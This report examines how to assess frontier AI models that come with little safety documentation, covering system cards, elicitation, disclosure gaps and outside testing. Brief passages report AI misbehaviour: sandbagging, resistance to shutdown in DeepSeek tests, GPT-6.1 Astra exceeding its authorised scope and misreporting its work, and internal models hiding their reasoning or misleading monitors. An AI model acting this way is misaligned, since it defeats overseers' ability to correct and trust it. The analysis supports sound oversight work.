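# Assessing the Safety of Frontier AI Systems with Little Public Documentation

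## What evidence does a safety assessment need, and in what ways can it be missing?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available when they are released. "General-purpose" means one model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering biology questions or operating a computer. In late 2026 they include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Some developers keep a model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training, also called weights) on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

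A safety assessment is an attempt to judge, from evidence, how likely a model is to contribute to serious harm and how well its developer has guarded against that. For example, a model that finds software flaws for a security team can also find them for a thief. Regulators, business customers, researchers and rating organisations have reasons to make such assessments, but most of them depend on what the developer chooses to publish. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from over 100 experts, lists this dependence among the main obstacles to good policy. Developers know how their models did in internal tests and what went wrong during development, but much of that knowledge stays inside the company. Some developers publish hundreds of pages with a model, while others publish nothing, publish late, or publish a document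 about a different version.

### The evidence an assessor looks for

A safety assessment usually starts with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with serious harm such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has tabulated the tests that eight developers described for their 2025 models. Anthropic tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could evade the screening of DNA orders, and also ran long virology tasks, 23 private hacking challenges, and simulated attacks on networks of 25 to 50 machines.

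The meaning of a score from such a test depends on elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, cites work by the evaluation organisation METR in which, on certain tasks, changes in elicitation affected the results far more than changes of model version. A capability claim that omits the elicitation is therefore a claim about one test configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) adds that a developer's result is a lower bound. If a company reports a success rate of 30% on hacking tasks, the model can do at least that well, and somebody with better tools or a larger budget may get 60%. A low score is therefore little evidence that a model lacks an ability unless the assessor knows how hard the testers tried.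 Models can also underperform on purpose, a behaviour called sandbagging that researchers have observed in experiments.

Safeguards are the measures that keep a deployed model from causing harm, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them from capabilities. For example, the ability to generate information about nuclear physics is a capability, while refusing to give details of bomb-building is a safety mitigation. A model's capabilities can grow without its safeguards improving, so an assessor wants to know who attacked the safeguards, for how long and with what success, and which safeguards were active in each test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes agentic tests, in which the model acts through software tools, run without the extra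 protections that the company applies in production. In those tests, the model had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models compared. That rate does not describe the product customers use, but it indicates how the model might respond to an attacker who got past the outer filters. For an open-weight model, results without those filters matter most, because whoever runs the model can leave them out.

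Third-party evaluation, in which a body other than the developer tests the system with or without the developer's cooperation, is useful for two reasons. Developers have a stake in the results of their own tests, and outsiders may elicit abilities that the developer's staff missed. How strong the test is depends on the terms of access. A week with the public product is a much weaker test than a month with a version from which the developer has removed the trained refusals.

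An assessor also needs evidence about how well the company protects the model's parameters and how it controls the model before release. Someone who steals a closed model's parameters can run it without the company's filters. The company's own staff may also use a model for months before any customer does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the company's controls among research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review between stages. Tests of the finished product provide little evidence about the earlier stages.

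OpenAI tightened those controls after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) alone to contain highly capable models. Incident records are valuable because they can show failures that the tests did not anticipate. Anthropic similarly wrote in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that recent disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had increased its uncertainty.

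Developers use a safety framework to turn these findings into decisions. The framework is a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if they appear. It usually centers on if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, the company adds security and monitoring. Anthropic's framework distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 after expert teams used the model in an exercise in which no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the judgement but asked what higher score would have triggered the threshold. Without a stated trigger, readers cannot check whether the decision followed from the result.

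### The system card

Most of this evidence reaches the public, if at all, in a system card (or model card), which a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which appeared at a conference in 2019, originally proposed cards of only one to two pages. They were a response to the concern that commercial systems, especially face recognition, made more errors on some groups of people than on others, and that buyers could not tell. The proposed card had nine sections, including intended use, evaluation data, training data and ethical considerations. It also gave the model's version, so that users could match known bugs to the right one. The paper included two example cards, one for a smile detector and one for a toxic comment detector.

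That template was not designed for models that might help with a cyberattack. *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for reporting evaluations, notes that the original card has no dedicated section for safety tests and risk assessments. Documentation has also expanded from the model alone to the system around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of the system card to Meta's argument that risk arises in the whole chain of data, model and product. It compares the model to an engine, which cannot be driven without a chassis and steering.

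By 2026 model documentation had become very long. Google published a 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon and a 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has separate parts on elicitation, external testing and evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested). There is still no standard format, and the gaps are in the areas that matter most to an assessor. In a sample of 100 model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found technical categories in more than 90%, but safety-critical categories often in fewer than 50%.

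Length is also a poor guide to how much a reader can verify. A reader can check which risks a card covers, whether it names the version tested, whether it describes the elicitation, and whether the conclusions fit the stated thresholds. With access to the product, a reader can also rerun public benchmarks, but cannot check private tests or training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the only data from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, used in training was the public training set. In November 2025 Anthropic corrected this, saying it had used a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. The reported scores came from a separate semi-private set, so the error probably did little harm, but readers had to wait for the company to find it. Even a long card can be hard for an experienced reader to interpret. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi writes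 that he often could not tell what scores in the Argon report meant, and that its comparisons switched between two older models so that the new one always won.

Readers also cannot confirm that a company's safety documents describe the model it is selling. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published quantitative safety results and all nine used dated or versioned identifiers, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model being served was the one described in the safety documents.

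### Six kinds of absence

Non-disclosure means that a developer has not published a given item, whatever the reason and whether or not it did the underlying work. The term covers quite different situations, and each of the six below has an invented example.

1. **The developer never ran the test.** A company releases a coding model without once measuring whether it can break into a network.
2. **The developer ran the test and did not publish it.** A company measures how far its model helps a novice to grow a pathogen, and files the answer internally.
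3. **The developer published late.** The model goes on sale in March and the card appears in June.
4. **The evidence covers a sibling model or an earlier version.** The card describes Model X, but customers receive X Turbo, which had further training in hacking tasks.
5. **The developer published the result without the method.** The card states that experts found no significant cyber risk, and omits the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts.
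6. **The developer showed the evidence to a government or an auditor, but not to the public.** A state institute reads the full results under a confidentiality agreement.

Outsiders cannot distinguish an unpublished test from one that was never run. In the Future of Life Institute's table, the row on automated AI research reads "Not Mentioned" for five of the eight developers. That entry is accurate, but it doesn't show whether any of the five ran such tests. Outsiders also cannot know about a confidential review unless somebody announces it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which covers reviews that developers host for outside evaluators, sets out four levels of publicity: no information, a statement that the review took place but not what it found, a summary report and a detailed report. Secrecy may make companies more willing to admit evaluators, but it also removes public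 pressure to fix what the evaluators find.

Late publication can cause harm because, by the time the document appears, customers have already built the model into their products. If the model is open-weight, nobody can recall the copies in circulation.

Evidence about a related model is often useful, depending on how closely the two models match. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases part of its risk judgement on the earlier assessment of Claude Fable 5, on the grounds that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new worrying properties. Readers can examine this argument because Anthropic states it. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as in two earlier cards, which readers then have to consult. According to thezvi, METR received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI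 research than the released model. Testing a stronger version makes the capability finding conservative, but it does not show how the released version behaves. A model can also change after release. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" continuously from May 2024, while Abraham and Bucknall document that the model behind it went through several versions.

A method missing from a model card has sometimes been published elsewhere. Google left the methods of its deceptive-alignment tests (checks on whether a model could covertly pursue its own aims) out of the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its researchers had published them in a separate paper. Meta's card for Llama 4 mentioned expert-designed tests of whether the model could help malicious actors carry out biological or chemical attacks, but the Future of Life Institute found no description of the tests' scope or method.

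### Safety, work and publication

People arguing about undocumented models tend to conflate whether the system is safe, whether the developer investigated its safety, and whether the developer published that work. The answers to these questions can differ. For safety and publication alone, all four combinations are possible, as these invented cases show.

| | Documented | Undocumented |
|---|---|---|
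| **Safe** | Thorough tests find little dangerous ability, and the card gives the results and methods. | A model has little dangerous ability and sound filters, but its developer publishes no card. |
| **Unsafe** | The card records that testers broke the filters within an hour, and the company releases the model anyway. | A model gives working help with a pathogen, and its developer publishes nothing. |

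A system card can document a dangerous model. In its card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI places the model at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and reports that resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) had regressed before the company adjusted the model's refusals. The released system's safety depends on how well those corrections work, and a candid card does not guarantee that they do.

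A developer that publishes no safety documentation may have tested its system thoroughly or not at all. Testing does not guarantee safety either. Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to identify risks does not imply that the risks are low, particularly where testers had limited access or resources.

Transparency and safety are also easy to confuse in ratings of AI companies. A transparency score rates how much a developer publishes, while a safety score rates how safe a system is or how sound its developer's safety practices are. The scorecard in *Silent Updates* rates transparency. It gives OpenAI 23 of 37 points and Meta 8, for such things as version identifiers, change logs and links between tests and products. A company could earn every point and still sell a dangerous model. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) audits the public cards of 14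 image and video generators for tests related to child sexual abuse material, and explicitly warns against reading absent documentation as absent safety measures.

A safety score for a poorly documented system needs to be reported with its coverage and bounds. Coverage is the share of assessment items with usable evidence. The bounds are the lowest and highest scores the system could have, depending on the values of the missing items. For example, suppose an assessment has ten items, each worth one point or none, and there is usable evidence for four, which earn three points. Coverage is then 40%, and the bounds are three and nine, because the six missing items could add between zero and six points.

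## Which frontier models have been released with little safety documentation?

Between March and July 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a major model without a system card. All three had signed public commitments to report on the safety of their models, so these releases drew more attention than similar ones by companies that had made no such commitments.

### Three releases in 2025

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and described it as its most capable model yet. On 9 April, Google had still not published a model card, as Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, had told them a week earlier that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson gave no results and did not answer whether the British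 or American government's AI safety institute had tested the model, although Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British one. Google published a technical report in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch, and critics complained that it had too little detail for anyone to judge the model's risks.

Google had promised more than this at a White House meeting in July 2023, where it and other developers pledged to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. The reports were to cover dangerous capabilities, limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google also promised to be transparent about its risk assessments. The Seoul text allows a company to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of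 proportion to the public benefit, but the company should then share the details with its home government. Google did not invoke this exception in its statement. The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote from these commitments set no deadline, which may be why a company could answer "forthcoming" and still claim to be keeping its word. Earlier that year, OpenAI had also published late, issuing the card for its Deep Research product weeks after the release.

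In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models that did better than some of its existing models at programming. It did not plan to publish a separate system card because, a spokesperson said, GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model." OpenAI was still publishing safety information about models it considered more capable. That same month, it described a new monitor that screened requests to o3 and o4-mini for biological and chemical threats. The decision not to publish a card for GPT-4.1 may have been reasonable, but OpenAI alone decided whether it counted as a frontier model, and without test results outsiders had no good way to check.

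xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025. It had not joined the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul ones. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a system card existed or would appear, and the company did not reply. The only information came from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, who wrote on X that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations on the model. He gave no results. If he was right, this was a case of tests that the developer ran and did not publish. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of reporting reckless and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly.

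Users soon found behaviour in Grok 4 that a model card might have warned them about. When asked for its opinion on political subjects, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said and answered accordingly. It also searched the web when asked for its surname, and picked up a meme in which an earlier Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI explained both faults publicly, changed the model's prompts and posted the changes online. This disclosure was useful, but it did not cover cyberattacks or biological weapons. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August 2025, several weeks after the release.

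### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI sells some of its models in a "Pro" version, which is slower and much more expensive than the ordinary one and is meant for the hardest tasks. On 5 March 2026 it released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together, but the system card covered only Thinking. Outside researchers published a post arguing that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and coordinating cyberattacks. They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, OpenAI had released it without any safety evaluation.

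The researchers had found the problem by accident while preparing a safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. They meant to run GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, but ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead, which cost them $6,000. Its scores were surprisingly high. On questions about reading scientific figures, it did about as well without tools as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did with them. They found no official result to compare with theirs, because OpenAI had not published a system card for GPT-5.2 Pro either. GPT-5.2 Pro came out on 11 December 2025, and the first model they thought clearly better, Opus 4.6, came out on 5 February 2026. Their best guess was that for about two months, the model best at biology with possible military or criminal uses had no public safety results.

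The researchers did not think GPT-5.4 Pro was likely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because OpenAI filters requests about biological and other weapons on all its closed models. They objected that outsiders were getting a false picture of what the best systems could do. They also said they would bet significant money that OpenAI had not tested Pro as thoroughly as Thinking, though this was their opinion, since they could not observe the company's internal work.

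Readers of the post pointed out that OpenAI had already explained its position. When it released o3-pro in 2025, OpenAI said that the product used the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to the o3 card. It explained more fully in the GPT-5 card that the Pro version of GPT-5 was the ordinary thinking model with a setting that uses more computing power to follow several lines of reasoning in parallel. OpenAI considered its tests of the ordinary model "strong proxies" for the Pro setting and did not repeat them.

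In one exception, OpenAI ran its biology evaluations on the Pro setting of GPT-5, because parallel computing can improve performance on some tests and the ordinary model was already near the company's High threshold for biology. The readers knew of no equally explicit statement for the later Pro versions, although OpenAI's documentation implied the same relationship.

The researchers then corrected their post. They acknowledged that the gap went back at least to o3-pro, that others had noticed it first, and that Pro versions were probably the Thinking models with extra software around them. They withdrew their claim that the safety community had largely ignored the issue, and said they should have looked harder into what Pro was. They kept their recommendation that outsiders quickly test major models after release. A reader commented that "no system card" could mislead, because a GPT-5.4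 card existed but left out Pro.

The correction changes the accusation but does not settle the disagreement about testing. One reader's argument for OpenAI's approach is that if a company has checked that a model is safe to release even when a malicious user builds software around it, the company's own software should not create a new danger. A determined customer can already approximate the Pro version by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer. This works imperfectly because OpenAI does not show customers the model's full reasoning.

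This argument works only if the original tests included that kind of effort, which can make a large difference. Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of attempts, each attempt is independent, and the selecting software always recognises a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts is then 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. Real gains are usually smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and selection is unreliable. Even so, a developer that tested only single attempts would have a poor estimate of what the Pro customer gets.

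Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had objected to the missing o3-pro card on different grounds, arguing that developers call the document a system card precisely because the model isn't all that matters. He said a company that skips a full assessment should say so and explain why. thezvi wanted the charts to include o3-pro's own results, since they would presumably differ from o3's.

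OpenAI's biology exception suggests a sensible rule. The ordinary model's results are a good substitute for testing the stronger setting when they fall far below a threshold, because a moderate improvement would not change the decision. Near a threshold, the stronger setting needs its own test. The public could not tell whether OpenAI had applied this rule to GPT-5.4 Pro, though OpenAI could have explained this in one sentence in the card.

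### What is public about the current models

By late 2026 the largest gaps were among Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, SemiAnalysis found safety results for a specific, named model in only 31 cases, nine of which had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with only general statements.

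The counting method makes the percentage look worse than it might under other rules. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. If a company published tests of only the largest of six sizes, the count would show one documented release and five undocumented ones. The total also includes 116 research models. SemiAnalysis warns against using the percentages to rank companies on safety, because companies name and divide their models differently. It gives no comparable figure for American developers.

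SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control (a system acting outside human control). This finding is more informative about the frontier, and it does not depend on how many small variants a company releases. The companies may have run such tests privately. Arab48 notes that DeepSeek, for example, says in a general document that it evaluates safety, attacks its own models to find weaknesses and manages risks internally. SemiAnalysis did not count such statements because they give no result for any particular model.

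The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also reviews nine companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. It includes six Western developers that SemiAnalysis leaves out and omits several Chinese ones, including Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Neither review covers Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and electric cars. *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro became the highest-scoring open-weight model on a widely used index of AI capabilities in September. Its score matched that of xAI's new Grok 4.7.

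The table below compares recent flagship models from eight developers with Google's well-documented Gemini 4 Argon. The entries are based on outside reviews and press reports, so an item marked "not checked" may still appear in the developer's own release documents. Several entries describe a company or an earlier model instead, and are labeled as such.

| Developer and model | System card | Dangerous-capability results | Elicitation method | Third-party evaluation | Safety framework |
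|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Yes, 14 pages | Yes, in a separate 217-page report | Yes, in the report | Yes, in the report | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.3 | Yes | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4.7 | Not checked | Not checked; earlier tests had no data on automated AI research | Not checked | Not checked | Yes |
| DeepSeek, V4.1-Flash-1017 | Technical report; safety content not checked | Not checked; no full set for any earlier model by 15 September | Not checked | Not checked for this model; one of V4 Pro in November | None by 3 June |
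| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Not checked | Not checked; no full set for any model by 15 September | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Not checked | Not checked; no full set for any model by 15 September | Not checked | Joint work with an outside firm in September; versions not checked | None by 3 June |
| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | Not checked | Not checked; no full set for any earlier model by 15 September | Not checked | Not checked | None by 3 June |
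| Xiaomi, MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Mistral, current flagship | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | No full one by 3 June |

*"Full set" means public results covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.*

The framework column is the most reliable for these eight developers. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and told Mistral, the leading European developer, to publish a full one. Meta and xAI had both published and updated theirs. However, a published framework does not necessarily restrict releases. The institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision, so the company could exceed its own limits without the framework requiring it to act.

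The system card entry for Meta comes from Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a collection of trading cards made from developers' published model cards. It includes Muse Spark 1.3 and the open-weight Muse Glimmer. This shows that Meta published documents for these models, but not that it did so on release day.

A page labelled "Model card" doesn't necessarily contain safety information. Hugging Face uses that label for the description page of any model, including DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, and such a page may contain a full safety report or only installation instructions.

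DeepSeek also shows how quickly documentation can become outdated. DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash on 10 September with benchmark results, prices and a link to a technical report. It said the new model outperformed the older V4 Pro, and that from 14 September it would send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until V4.1 Pro was ready. On 17 October it replaced V4.1-Flash with an updated version, V4.1-Flash-1017. In early November, a Chinese software developer tested the service sold as V4 Pro on 50 tasks of his own. The service passed 32, while the August version of V4 Pro had passed 24. 凤凰网's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, concluded that DeepSeek had quietly begun trials of V4.1 Pro. The announced switch to V4.1-Flash might also explain the difference, and a private test with 50 tasks is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

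A substantial outside evaluation of V4 Pro followed in late November. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to test the August version, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*, which cites the South China Morning Post. The evaluation covered five risk areas, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia found that the model had limited ability to copy itself or deceive its makers, but resisted being shut down in some tests. It also found the August version substantially safer than the April version.

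Concordia said that DeepSeek had agreed not to change or block the results. That makes the report more credible than an ordinary commissioned study, although the client still paid for it. The timing is a bigger limitation. The results appeared three months after the model, and more than two months after DeepSeek had said it would start sending V4 Pro customers to a different model. They provide little evidence about V4.1-Flash, which has a new architecture.

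Other Chinese developers have started to use outside evaluators. Concordia worked with Z.ai in September on the risks of Z.ai's open-weight models, and Tencent hired two firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, to examine its Hy4 model. These recent arrangements suggest that the SemiAnalysis count, which ends in mid-September, may already understate what Chinese companies disclose.

Alibaba moved towards a closed product with Qwen4-Max, which it released on 16 November without the weights, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Outsiders can test the model through Alibaba's service but cannot examine or modify its weights, so they depend more on what the company publishes.

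### Why developers publish little

OpenAI justified GPT-4.1's limited safety documentation by saying that the model was not at the frontier, and many developers could give the same reason in 2026. By late November, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the index that Franzen used, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives estimates that Chinese models trail by three to six months and that the gap may grow to nine. The 2023 White House pledge would not have covered any of these trailing models, since it applied only to models more powerful than the state of the art.

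A relative standard is flawed because progress at the frontier doesn't make other models less dangerous. A model nine months behind in November 2026 would be roughly level with the best models of February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published a system card for that model because its abilities seemed to warrant one. An open-weight model with the same abilities deserves at least as much testing, because anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. Being behind the frontier is a good reason to publish less only if the model also falls well short of the abilities that cause concern.

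Developers may also say that a new model closely resembles one they have tested, as OpenAI did for the Pro versions. This reasoning can save a lot of duplicated work, but how far it applies depends on what has changed. DeepSeek called V4.1-Flash-1017 a minor update but claimed substantial improvements in reasoning, coding and agentic tasks in its technical report, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. Coding and agentic ability are closely related to the ability to carry out cyberattacks, so an update that engineers consider minor can still require new safety tests.

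Observers blame time pressure for late or missing safety documentation more often than companies do. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that developers feel more pressure than before to be first and fastest. The pace has since increased. Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI released eight models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's list. But OpenAI published a card for GPT-6.2 Astra during that period, so speed does not make documentation impossible. Time pressure better explains a card that is three weeks late than one that never appears. A company that finished its tests before release, as Google said it had, already has most of the material it needs for a card.

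A shortage of safety staff may partly explain why some companies publish little. The Future of Life Institute, for example, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Researchers writing about GPT-5.4 Pro thought that one to three people could run a quick independent assessment of a new model, and that computing costs were the main obstacle. If they are right, a lack of staff can explain why a company published no 200-page report, but it hardly explains why a company that could afford to train a frontier model published no results at all.

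Chinese developers work under different rules, which may partly explain the pattern there. SemiAnalysis says that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess a frontier model's dangerous capabilities or publish the results. China's latest AI Safety Governance Framework warns of models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or acquire resources without permission, but according to SemiAnalysis it creates no mandatory duties tied to what a model can do.

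A company in this position may report to officials and see little reason to report to the public. Its filings could contain useful evidence that outsiders never see. But if the rules focus on applications, the filings may not cover biological or loss-of-control risks either. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers accept that the regulatory environment accounts for much of Z.ai's and Alibaba's record, but still criticise both for leaving the most serious risks entirely to government guidance. Concordia's recent work suggests that the rules don't fully explain the lack of documentation, since DeepSeek commissioned a public evaluation while operating under them.

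Some companies give no reason. xAI did not answer when Nolan asked about Grok 4, so any account of its motives is guesswork.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so the public may have no document about a model used only internally. Staff can still give such a model access to code, computers and research, and it may be more capable than any model on the market.

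The public usually learns about these models from company statements or leaks. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a day before its annual developer conference. According to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users what work it had done. Cancelling the release is what one would hope for after such a result, but her statement left out how often the failures occurred and how much OpenAI's own staff would go on using the model.

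In November, Axios reported warnings from inside Anthropic and OpenAI about models more powerful than those on the market. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* summarises the report, which drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and that in some tests the systems had been difficult or even impossible to control. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

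The number of sources makes the report hard to dismiss, but readers cannot tell which models or tests it refers to, how the companies set those tests up, or how common the failures were. Developers sometimes build tests to provoke bad behaviour, so a reported failure could come from an extreme experiment or from everyday use, and a system card would normally specify which.

Some safety frameworks, including Google DeepMind's, now cover internal deployment, and the Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to evaluate a model's risks before staff use it widely. Neither DeepMind's framework nor the institute's recommendation requires a company to publish anything about a particular internal model.

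The boundary between internal use and release is also becoming less clear. In November, Musk planned to give Grok 4.8 to a limited group of users while engineers were still training it, with no date for a general release, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). If 凤凰网 was right about V4.1 Pro, DeepSeek's customers were using an unannounced model under an old name. A developer that publishes its card on the official release day can leave these early users with no safety information.

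## What can outsiders establish without the developer's documents?

An assessor can test a model without a system card if the developer sells access to the model or publishes its weights. Government institutes, research groups and a few individuals have tested models that came with little safety information. Their tests provide good evidence about what a model can do and what it refuses to do, but almost none about how the developer trained the model, how it protects its systems, or how its staff use the model.

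### What each kind of access reveals

A paying customer can run benchmarks, make requests that the product should refuse, and try to get around the refusals. These tests measure the model together with the developer's hidden instructions and filters, as they stood on the day of the test. If the product won't write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), the customer usually can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter. The customer also has to trust the developer about which version answered.

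The results of even simple behavioural tests can depend on the language of the questions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages. It found that the answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A tester who worked only in English would have called the model relatively uncensored.

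Downloaded weights give a tester much more control. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it ran the model on cloud GPUs with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. It then reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to rule out a configuration error, which can make a capable model look weak. Downloaded weights also stay the same, so another laboratory can repeat the test a year later.

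Researchers can also look inside a model if they have its weights. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used *DeepSight*, a toolkit from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, to compare how several models behave with how they represent safe and harmful requests internally. Models with clear internal separation did not always behave safely. Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT kept safe and harmful requests extremely far apart internally, yet scored only about 40% on a test involving medical falsehoods. GLM-4.5-Air separated fairness and privacy unusually cleanly, but its overall text safety score was a modest 66%. This kind of inspection may help explain a failure that behavioural tests have already found, but it can't yet replace those tests.

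The same weights can come with different safeguards, depending on who hosts them. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026), a little-known auditor working alone, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in two configurations. One was Moonshot's own service, with the model's reasoning on and a filter active. The other was a copy of the official weights on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no filter. Because the filter and the reasoning setting both changed, either could explain a difference in the results. But customers use K3 in both forms, and testing only one would not show how they differ.

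Some evidence is unavailable even to someone with the weights, and training data is the clearest case. If a model has seen a benchmark's answers in training, its score partly reflects memory, and an outsider can rarely prove this without the data. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) is an example of fuller disclosure. It describes six models (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2) that developers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released with 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 intermediate versions, training logs and code. The report has a section on removing benchmark questions from the data, which readers can check against the released data.

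Only the developer can run a closed model with its safeguards off, or let someone else do so. A customer's test therefore measures what the model can do while its safeguards limit it. The table shows what outsiders can learn from each kind of access.

| Evidence | From paid access | From downloaded weights | Only from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Performance with the safeguards on | Performance with any settings, tools and budget | For a closed model, performance with the safeguards off |
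| Safeguards | How the whole product responds to harmful requests and attacks | How the model's own refusals hold up | Which layer blocked a request, and how often each layer fails |
| Training data | Indirect hints, such as weak scores on new tests | The same hints, plus some from inspecting the model | The data, and its overlap with benchmarks |
| Security of the weights | Nothing | Irrelevant once the weights are public | Who can reach the weights, and past breaches |
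| Internal use | Nothing | Nothing | What staff let the model do, and what went wrong |
| Account monitoring | At most, whether the company notices the tester | None exists on a private copy | Detection rates and the number of banned accounts |

Incidents, leaks and lawsuits sometimes reveal information that outsiders could not otherwise get. Ordinary users also make discoveries, as when they found that Grok 4 was searching for Elon Musk's opinions. Assessors cannot plan around these sources because they are unpredictable.

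### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

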